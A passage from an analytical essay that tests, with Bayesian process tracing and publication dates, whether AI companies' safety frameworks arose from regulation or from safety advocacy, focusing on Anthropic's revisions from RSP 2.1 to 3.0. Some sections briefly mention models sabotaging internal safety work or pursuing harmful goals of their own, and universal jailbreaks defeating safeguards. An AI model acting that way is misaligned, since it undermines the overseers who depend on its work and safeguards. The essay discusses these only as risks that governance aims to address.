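| Probability under the regulation-driven account | Initial confidence 25% | Initial confidence 50% | Initial confidence 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 67% | 86% |
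| 0.5 | 29% | 55% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 22% | 46% | 72% |

Someone who starts out 25% confident in the advocacy account ends up favoring it only in the top row, and someone who starts at 75% favors it in every row. In the bottom row, the observation counts slightly against advocacy. A person might choose 0.7 if they think the company expected regulation to return and was strengthening its safeguards to influence the new rules. So two people can agree on every fact about a revision and still disagree about which account it supports.

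Fairfield and Charman accept that such numbers involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They suggest starting from equal odds, trying several starting points, or reporting only the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own starting odds. People who begin far apart may still agree on which way the evidence points. Two people who reach different results can also use the numbers to check whether they started with different levels of confidence or expect different behaviour from a regulation-driven company. If they disagree about that behaviour, they can argue about it with evidence from other industries.

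### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists often sort evidence without using numbers. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests that Stephen Van Evera devised and Andrew Bennett developed. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, while failing weakens it only somewhat. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, but single tests that can do this are rare in social science. A straw-in-the-wind test makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible.

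The regulation-driven account fails a hoop test if a company had no reason to expect regulation when it wrote its framework. All three companies had reason to expect it, so the account is still worth testing. An internal memo in which executives decided to drop a threshold because federal rules were no longer likely would be a smoking gun, meaning strong evidence for the account. For the advocacy-driven account, the smoking gun might be minutes showing that safety staff had stopped executives from withdrawing the framework. Companies rarely publish such documents, so their absence is little evidence against either account.

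Bennett pointed out in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) that the tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, and likelihood ratios show how. For a hoop test, suppose an observation has a probability of 0.95 under one account and 0.6 under the other. Seeing it raises the odds on the first account by a factor of only about 1.6, but failing to see it cuts them to an eighth of what they were. For a smoking-gun test, suppose the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.01. Seeing the observation then multiplies the odds by 20, but failing to see it lowers them by only about a fifth.

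Which test applies depends on what the investigator already believes. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse's trainer is found dead with a surgical knife on him. The knife is a smoking gun for the theory that he meant to injure the horse if such a knife is extremely unusual, but a straw in the wind if it is only a bit odd. Similarly, a competitor clause in a safety framework looks incriminating to someone who thinks advocates would never accept one, but ordinary to someone who knows that METR recommended one in 2023.

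Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, by analogy with sound, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The ratio of 2 in the worked example is about 3 decibels, roughly the smallest change in loudness that people notice. They suggest that decisive evidence needs about 30 decibels, a likelihood ratio of 1,000. They criticise one of Bennett's examples, a supposed smoking gun with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, because it reaches only 6 decibels. A single piece of evidence from public documents about AI companies will seldom come close to 30 decibels.

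### Combining observations

Weak observations can add up to strong evidence, but only if each one adds something new. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 1,024, which would meet the 30-decibel standard. In an example from Fairfield and Charman, an informant tells a researcher the same story that a newspaper printed seven months earlier. The informant may have read it there, in which case the two sources are worth little more than one. An AI company's announcement of a revision and a post by the employee who led it have the same problem, particularly if both appear on the same day. Three companies that loosen similar safeguards may also have copied one another. Five observations with a ratio of 2 would raise an undecided person's confidence from 50% to 97% if they were independent, but to only 67% if the last four repeated the first.

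Most companies probably had both motives, and 67% confidence in the advocacy-driven account would not mean that advocates supplied two-thirds of the motive. Fairfield and Charman deal with mixed causes by replacing two rival explanations with five. Here, those would be almost entirely regulation, mostly regulation, an equal mixture, mostly advocacy and almost entirely advocacy. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier recommends work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations need not exclude one another. The evidence may rule out the two extremes fairly easily, but telling "mostly regulation" from "mostly advocacy" is harder, because both predict some of each kind of behaviour and the likelihood ratios between them will usually be closer to one. The answer may also differ between companies, so a revision by Anthropic should change the odds for Anthropic much more than for OpenAI or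 Google DeepMind.

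## Evidence from dates: which pressures eased in 2025, and when companies published

Governments changed what they wanted from AI companies in several ways in 2025. The revocation eased the pressure, but some of the other changes increased it. A company that writes its framework with regulation in mind should care about the EU and California as well as the US federal government. Testing the regulation-driven account therefore requires comparing the dates of government actions with the dates when companies published their frameworks.

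### Pressure from Washington

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after the revocation, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, reports that the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's joint statement. The United States also withdrew from joint testing with other countries' AI safety institutes.

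In June the Commerce Department changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute, the NIST office that tested companies' models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as freeing innovators from censorship and regulation. But CAISI kept much of the institute's work. It could still make voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluate whether their models would help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

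The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 was also mixed. It directed agencies to remove rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI-related funds. It also gave CAISI more work evaluating models for national security risks, but it did not call for companies to write or keep a safety framework. The federal government still wanted to test models for dangerous abilities but no longer planned to regulate the companies that develop them.

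The administration and its allies in Congress also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried and failed to revive it in the annual defence bill that autumn. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some states' broadband funding at risk. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down.

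The attempted ban affects the timing of the test. In the economists' formula for self-regulation, *p* is the chance of a law passing if firms do nothing. For an American law, *p* was probably lowest in May and June 2025, when the House had passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, rather than in January. After the Senate rejected the ban, companies had good reason to expect state laws.

### Pressure from Brussels and the states

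European pressure was already in place when US pressure eased. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2025. European officials were meanwhile drafting a Code of Practice that developers could use to show they met those duties. Pistillo noted at the time that the second draft, from December 2024, included a commitment to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" and give it to the EU's AI Office. So a company with European customers knew a month before the revocation that it would probably need something like a framework by the following summer.

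The EU published the final Code on 10 July 2025. The passage that METR quotes requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The duties began on schedule in August, though the European Commission could not enforce them for another year.

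California then passed the first American law to require a framework. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days, as Zhu points out. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, to take effect in 2027.

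Other governments were moving in the same direction. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) listed China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, South Korea's Basic Act on AI and a reporting scheme run by the G7 and the OECD. They thought it was too early to tell whether any of these would work.

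Overall, companies no longer had the reporting duty or, more importantly, the prospect of federal rules for the time being. Pressure from binding rules fell only at the federal level. Britain softened its tone somewhat when it also declined to sign the Paris statement and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but it kept testing models. By January 2026, a large American developer was under more legal pressure to have a framework than at any time under Biden, when no law required one.

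### Seven frameworks in fifteen days

The two calendars look like this for the year after the revocation.

| Date | Governments | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | |
| 3 February | | Meta's first |
| 4 February | | Google DeepMind's FSF 2.0 |
| 6 February | | G42's first |
| 8 February | | Microsoft's first |
| 9 February | | Amazon's first |
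| 10 February | Paris summit opens | xAI's first, as a draft |
| 11 February | Vance speaks; the summit ends | Cohere's first |
| 17 February | | NVIDIA's first |
| 31 March to 14 May | | RSP 2.1, Preparedness Framework version 2, RSP 2.2 |
| 22 May | House passes a ban on state AI laws | |
| 3 June | US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | |
| 1 July | Senate removes the ban | |
| 10 July | EU publishes its Code of Practice | |
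| 23 July | White House publishes the AI Action Plan | |
| 2 August | EU duties begin | |
| 20 August | | xAI's final version |
| 22 September | | FSF 3.0 |
| 29 September | Newsom signs SB 53 | |
| December | Trump's order against state laws; Hochul signs the RAISE Act | |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 comes into force | |

Seven of the twelve companies with frameworks published their first one in February 2025. Zhu gives the exact dates, most of which can be checked against other evidence. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, issued a press release on 6 February. Microsoft labelled its document "Version 1 (February 2025)". Amazon's file name contains "2 7 final 2 9", which fits publication on 9 February. In March, METR (2025) linked to a Cohere file with "february-2025" in its name.

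Magic, a coding start-up, published its first framework in July 2024, two weeks after the Korean company Naver. No other company published a first framework until February 2025, when seven did so within fifteen days, and no others followed. Bengio and colleagues reported that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, and all of that growth happened in those fifteen days.

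The Seoul deadline is the obvious explanation. Six of the seven companies published by the last day of the Paris summit. The seventh, NVIDIA, was not one of the original sixteen signatories. The UK government added new names to the pledge's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, and NVIDIA published ten days later.

Several companies gave the same explanation themselves. Microsoft was the most explicit, writing that its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) "has its genesis in" the Seoul commitments. Meta said it was publishing "in line with the commitment we made" at Seoul, and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* cites the commitments in its first footnote. These statements deserve some caution because keeping a promise is good publicity. But a company that wanted credit for acting on conscience would have had little reason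 to credit governments, and the dates support what the companies wrote.

Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) was also written with Washington in mind. Most of its opening argument is about open-source AI, which Meta called "essential for cementing America's position" in innovation, growth and national security. Meta had made similar arguments under Biden, so the change of president may not have influenced the wording. Either way, Meta evidently saw no conflict between pleasing the new administration and publishing a framework the administration had not asked for.

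Although governments set the date for the February frameworks, safety researchers supplied much of the content. G42 (2025) credited METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, with helping to shape its governance and safeguards. The British government had also brought researchers and companies together at a conference in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024. It had announced that September that GovAI would co-host and that signatories would work on their frameworks with outside experts (*UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*).

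Some frameworks written to a government deadline were thinner than those the first three companies wrote without one, but not all were token documents. METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. Those from the first three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all nine. Among the later frameworks, Meta's, Microsoft's and G42's also had all nine and Amazon's had eight, while xAI's had six, NVIDIA's five and Cohere's four. METR looked at the versions current in December 2025 and recorded only whether an element was present, not how strictly it bound the company.

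### The companies that missed the deadline

Eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments had still not published a full framework in late 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories.

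Some companies published on time but did not keep the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original sixteen signatories a week after the summit and found that ten had not publicly met every part of the pledge, including Meta and xAI, which had published. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found vague risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

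Nobody punished the companies that missed the deadline. The text of the pledge, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains no penalties. Mistral is based in France, which hosted the summit where the pledge fell due, and Samsung is based in South Korea, which had organised the pledge with Britain. If governments were pressing companies hard to publish, Mistral and Samsung should have been among the easiest to press.

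Fifteen of the twenty signatories had no framework at the time of the revocation. If federal pressure had been the main reason to write one, the American companies among the fifteen should have been the most likely to let the deadline pass without publishing, because their own government had just eased that pressure.

| Headquarters | First published in February 2025 | No full framework by late 2025 |
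|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Elsewhere | Cohere, G42 | 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Five of the seven American companies published, compared with two of the eight elsewhere. The numbers are small, and the American group includes some of the world's largest technology companies, which have more staff to write frameworks and face more critics if they don't. Inflection had also lost two of its three founders and most of its team to Microsoft in 2024. So the table does not show that losing federal pressure made companies more diligent, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had been writing frameworks to satisfy the federal government.

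Pressure from other companies may explain part of the difference. A company whose closest rivals all have a framework would stand out without one, whatever governments or its own researchers want. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined later. All six members had frameworks by the end of the Paris summit. Only six of the other fourteen signatories ever published one.

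### How much the dates can decide

The revocation might have made no difference in February simply because the documents were nearly finished. Fifteen days is very little time to write a framework, or even to make revisions like those in FSF 2.0, and signatories had been discussing their drafts since at least the November conference. On 7 February OpenAI reported in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* that it was "actively working on a revised version" of its Preparedness Framework and planned to publish it later in the year. It also restated its commitment to the promises it had made at Bletchley and Seoul.

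This objection is weaker than it looks, because the revocation was expected. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump won the election on 5 November. Companies therefore had about three months to slow down or shelve their drafts, and they could have abandoned even a finished document and lost only the work already done. But five of the seven companies had published before Vance's speech, so we can't infer from their timing how they would have reacted to it.

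The February wave counts clearly against the version of the regulation-driven account in which companies respond only to the federal government. It helps much less in deciding between the advocacy-driven account and a version in which companies also respond to other governments. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of publishing in February was 20% for a signatory that cared only about Washington, 70% for one that took its pledge to other governments seriously, and 50% for one that safety researchers had persuaded. The last figure is lower than the second because researchers had no particular reason to want publication in February. A company's publication then favours advocacy over the Washington-only explanation by 2.5 to 1, but favours the international pledge over advocacy by 1.4 to 1. These ratios can't be multiplied across the seven publications as if they were independent, since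 the same deadline prompted all of them.

The wave is also weak evidence about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had frameworks before Seoul and could have met the deadline by doing nothing. Of the three, only Google DeepMind issued a new version for the summit, six days before it opened. Because FSF 1.0 already existed, FSF 2.0 is slightly better evidence of the company's own reasons than the seven companies' first frameworks are of theirs, though Google may also have wanted something new to show in Paris.

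Later dates are more useful for these three companies. If federal pressure had been keeping their frameworks up to date, revisions should have slowed once it eased. Instead, the companies published four versions in the sixteen months before the revocation and five in the rest of 2025. Four of the five came out by mid-May, before the EU's duties began and while an American law looked increasingly unlikely. A company preparing for the EU's duties would also have been revising its framework that spring, so the pace alone can't rule out regulation as the cause. The spring revisions are still useful evidence because when Anthropic and OpenAI made them, no law anywhere yet required a framework, and both companies were about as free to loosen their promises as they would ever be.

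## Evidence from texts: Anthropic's revisions of 2025 and its rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic made only small changes to its safety framework in 2025, although it was free to make larger ones. It revised the framework twice that spring, first adding thresholds for future models and then narrowing a security standard. Both revisions kept the promise to pause if safeguards fell short. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the February 2026 rewrite, which removed that promise.

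### Thresholds for more dangerous models

RSP 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025 and mostly concerned models more dangerous than any Anthropic had yet built. The policy already had a threshold for models that could help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic added another, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Under the working definition in RSP 2.2, such a model would let a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

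The company also split its threshold for automated AI research in two. A model reaches the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it can do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. It reaches the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic measures that progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better methods. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power behind the leading models grew about 4.2 times a year. Better algorithms multiplied effective compute by a further 2.8 each year, and improvements made after training by about 3. Together these give growth of roughly 35 times a year. Two years of such growth in one year would be 35², or about 1,200 times, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000.

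At AI R&D-4, Anthropic promised ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing harmful goals of their own. At AI R&D-5, it promised at least ASL-4 security, which would have to stop states from stealing the weights. It had not worked out what ASL-4 involved, so the new thresholds required almost nothing of it in 2025. But no government had asked for these particular thresholds, and on paper they committed the company to very expensive work later, which is modest evidence for the advocacy-driven account.

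RSP 2.1 also loosened a promise. Anthropic had said it would define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It now promised only to reconsider its list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. According to the changelog, thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, so the old promise added needless complexity. The shorter summary on Anthropic's updates page mentions the new promise but not the old one. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to define the tests for ASL-4 by the time of its first ASL-3 model, which arrived less than two months after RSP 2.1.

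In the introduction to RSP 2.1, Anthropic wrote that the policy followed the spirit of METR's framework and of "emerging government policy proposals in the UK, EU, and US", and that it helped satisfy the White House and Seoul commitments. Ten weeks after the revocation, then, the company still presented its policy as helping to meet a Biden-era pledge. Anthropic had also credited both researchers and governments in the first RSP, where it named Paul Christiano and ARC Evals alongside emerging government policy, but RSP 3.0 has no such passage.

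### Which employees the security standard has to stop

RSP 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed a footnote about employees who might steal a model's weights. The ASL-3 security standard lists the attackers that Anthropic must be able to stop, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and its own staff. In RSP 2.1, the company promised to deal with "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In RSP 2.2, it promised to deal with "basic insider risk" and excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state.

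Anthropic counts as "sophisticated" anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, even an employee with no special skill at theft. The standard no longer covers the people with the easiest route to the weights.

Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The company had been preparing for this because it expected its next models to be increasingly likely to need the standard, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic therefore knew when it changed the standard that it would probably have to meet it soon. The obvious criticism is that the company weakened the standard because it couldn't meet the original one.

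Anthropic argues in the changelog that stopping these insiders would hardly reduce the risk. The danger at the first weapons threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights. At the first AI research threshold, the danger is mostly that a model sabotages work inside the company, which doesn't involve theft.

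This answers only part of the criticism, because a single employee who stole the weights and published them would give everyone a model without safeguards. Karnofsky's account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also partly supports the criticism. He recalls that Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even skilled colleagues with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without some of the measures it built.

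Regulation seems unlikely to have caused the change, because no government had drawn the distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders. A forthcoming model explains the timing much better. Anthropic's promise was about to apply, so the company had to decide exactly what it meant, and it chose an interpretation it could satisfy.

The activation of ASL-3 is better evidence of motive than the footnote. Anthropic was no longer confident that Claude Opus 4 was safely below the weapons threshold, though it had not shown that the model had reached it. Under the RSP, it had to treat such a model as though it had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky says the work that followed involved many departments. Engineers had to build the filters into production systems and keep them cheap to run, while other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests that the filters blocked and decide which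 customers to exempt. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he is confident that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the RSP.

On the day Anthropic switched these safeguards on, the House of Representatives passed its ten-year ban on state AI laws. A company that kept its framework only to satisfy American legislators could have resolved any doubt in its own favour and declared the model below the threshold. Anthropic applied the safeguards instead, which favours the advocacy explanation. The evidence is weaker because the EU's duties were only ten weeks away and Anthropic later described the costs as reasonable.

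### What RSP 3.0 changed

RSP 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main change is to separate what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Earlier versions presented both as Anthropic's own commitments.

| Ability of the model | Anthropic's promise in RSP 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in RSP 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better |
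| Helps expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | ASL-4, not yet defined | ASL-3-strength protections for more kinds of use |
| Could sabotage work that later safety depends on | No separate threshold | Regular reports on abilities, monitoring and risk |
| Does all the work of an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security and a written safety case | No separate threshold |
| Packs two years of AI progress into one | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written safety case | Research projects, closer monitoring and reports |

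Stronger measures appear only in the recommendations for the industry. One is security that should stop most attacks by states, roughly the fourth of the think tank RAND's five security levels. Anthropic calls the recommendations its "north star" but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of threats. GovAI found no explanation for the removal and suggested that Anthropic may now think these weapons unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers.

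The largest commitment lost in the rewrite is the promise to pause. Under RSP 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights. It would also stop training any model at least as capable until the security was in place. For ASL-4 and above, the promise was only implied, because Anthropic had not written those standards. Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards in operation by 2026, so the promise it removed mattered mainly for future models. GovAI similarly notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had.

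Some readers took RSP 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would never pause. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But it had always had that freedom, and the clarification doesn't commit it to anything.

Two kinds of document partly replace the lost promise. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Each report must estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic argues that it can proceed partly because rivals' models already create the danger, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers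 a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and the public version omits important information. Karnofsky would have preferred to require outside review earlier, and says the threshold is so late partly because the team ran out of time to refine it.

The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of non-binding goals. The goals Anthropic mentions in its announcement include finding more weaknesses in its own systems than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do, and keeping central records of all important development work so that AI can search them for suspicious behaviour. Another goal is to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that become stricter as risk grows. By early April, Anthropic had reported meeting two of its goals. However, one of these was only to launch some ambitious security research, and Anthropic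 then set more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

### The clause about competitors

Anthropic began making its promises more dependent on competitors before the revocation. The first RSP let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". GovAI recounts the example given, in which a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling Comparing Government Guidance and Company Policy* noted that this was also the only case in which the first RSP mentioned communicating with governments.

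In October 2024, RSP 2.0 made the exception much wider. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The exception no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor or the catastrophe to be imminent. Anthropic argued that it would add little to a danger that already existed. If it used the clause, it would admit how high the overall risk was and "invest significantly" in making the case for regulation to the US government.

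This was looser than the competitor clause that METR had recommended in 2023, which was a last resort for when lobbying had failed. Anthropic could relax its safeguards and lobby at the same time.

RSP 3.0 reverses the starting point. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones, whereas it now begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. An appendix contains the details:

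- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could pack two years of AI progress into one, and clearly no rival will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safeguards, and will delay if it has to.
- If one rival introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

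Anthropic still promises to pause in two situations, though either may be hard to recognise. A company rarely knows what its rivals have in training. Karnofsky thinks the appendix has little upside or downside as written.

The dates are hard to reconcile with any explanation that relies on Trump's revocation of Biden's order. Anthropic widened the clause three months before the revocation and three weeks before the presidential election. Newsom's veto of Senate Bill 1047 may have made regulation look less likely, but it probably came too late to influence the draft. Both revisions of 2025 left the wider clause unchanged. If federal pressure had been holding Anthropic to its promises, the largest change should have come after that pressure eased, but Anthropic had already changed the clause while Biden was president.

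### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

How much Anthropic gave up in February 2026 depends on how binding its old policy was. GovAI's researchers point out that the competitor clause had made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. Karnofsky says the company could always revise the policy. But he concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

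One critic who replied to Karnofsky in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* blamed the staff more directly, saying that Anthropic employees had stated on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP did bind the company, and had contrasted it with vaguer assurances about not speeding up AI development. According to this critic, none of them had said that the commitments applied only if other companies made similar ones. Another critic thought that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in such claims but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He also argued that his own writing had always described the policies as a route to regulation and had generally discussed exceptions for competitors.

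Another objection was that a company that can change a commitment at any time has not made one. Karnofsky replied that this one had been hard to change, since he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to get it.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He added that Karnofsky, who now called the old approach a mistake, had not worked at Anthropic when it made those commitments. In a comment reproduced in the same piece, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would probably feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever had any faith in the policy.

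GovAI's researchers were negative at first but became more positive. They worried that without the promise Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might copy the looser terms but not the new reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They saw three options for the company: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use its exception, or drop the promise openly and explain why. They preferred the last. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and complained that it would be "grading its own homework".

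Anthropic has since dealt with a small part of that complaint. Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

In its announcement, Anthropic gives three reasons why the old policy had stopped working. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, there was an "anti-regulatory political climate", and a single company could hardly meet the requirements for the most advanced models. It cites RAND, which judged the highest of its own five security levels "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would go against the policy's intention.

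Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME similar reasons, saying that rivals had not followed Anthropic's example and that adequate regulation was not coming.

Under the original plan, a company would reach a threshold, add safeguards, and use its test results to persuade governments and other companies to act. This required convincing results. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could no longer show that the biological risk was low, so it added safeguards. But nine months later, even after supporting a large laboratory trial, it couldn't show that the risk was high either. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky expects companies to face this uncertainty for a long time. He argues that a company that paused in the meantime would look alarmist, and that its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

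Karnofsky puts more weight on the faults of the old policy than on politics. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within about two years. He thinks that securing the weights against states by then would have required pausing development, potentially for years. He doesn't think this prospect led staff to make unreasonable decisions about whether a model had crossed a threshold, but he says he felt the pressure. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4 but that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out. RSP 3.0 then dropped that threshold.

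As with the insider footnote, Anthropic loosened a requirement shortly before it might have had to meet it. Neither account of the frameworks' origin predicts this pattern, which fits the simpler explanation that companies discover how hard their promises are to keep as their models approach the thresholds. Anthropic did keep some of the obligations it would have had. It had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Claude Opus 4.6 that same day.

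### What the reasons suggest about motive

Anthropic's remark about the political climate comes close to an awkward admission that would favour the regulation-driven account, but safety advocates who had been counting on a law could also have written it. Both accounts therefore imply that Anthropic's promise to pause was safer while regulation seemed likely, either because Anthropic needed the promise to influence governments (the regulation-driven account) or because it needed governments to bind its rivals (the advocacy account).

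Whether Anthropic kept asking for a law should help distinguish these motives. In RSP 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations was probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Karnofsky compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration assesses medicines. Such a regime would go well beyond California's SB 53, and a company hoping for light regulation would be unlikely to propose it.

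But proposals commit a company to little when no government is about to adopt them. GovAI's researchers argue that if only regulation can solve the problem Anthropic describes, the company should be pushing harder for it. Some critics thought Anthropic's leaders were treating political will as outside their control when they could help to create it. One defender answered that Anthropic encourages legislation by publishing risks, inviting outside review and setting out what the industry needs.

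Karnofsky's role is some evidence for the advocacy explanation. If Anthropic had loosened its policy because it no longer needed to impress governments, its executives or lobbyists would probably have led the change, and safety staff would have resisted. Instead, Karnofsky, one of the people who had urged companies to adopt these policies, spent a year arguing for the rewrite. He began a month after the revocation, but he had just joined Anthropic full-time with the RSP as his main job, which explains the timing at least as well. He also says he had given up on sufficient regulation some time earlier. Critics pointed out that he and Anthropic's leaders stand to gain financially from the company's success, so his background doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

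The promises that Anthropic kept and dropped don't fit the simplest regulation-driven account either. RSP 2.2 still included a promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. Dropping it would have been an easy concession to a new administration that wanted fewer rules, but Anthropic kept it for more than a year after the revocation. RSP 3.0 then dropped it along with the far more demanding promise to pause. IAPS, a think tank, had recommended that companies say when they would alert the authorities, so even the promise to notify was not purely a response to government pressure.

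New laws may have had more influence on what Anthropic added. SB 53 took effect eight weeks before the rewrite, and GovAI found that the information in Risk Reports was broadly consistent with what California and the EU's Code of Practice already expected companies to give regulators. Some of the new transparency therefore required less of Anthropic than it appears to. But RSP 3.0 also goes beyond the company's legal duties, which Anthropic handles in a separate compliance framework. Neither California nor the EU required Anthropic to promise to keep its ASL-3 filters, or to delay a model because it was ahead of its rivals.

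## Evidence from texts: OpenAI's revision of April 2025

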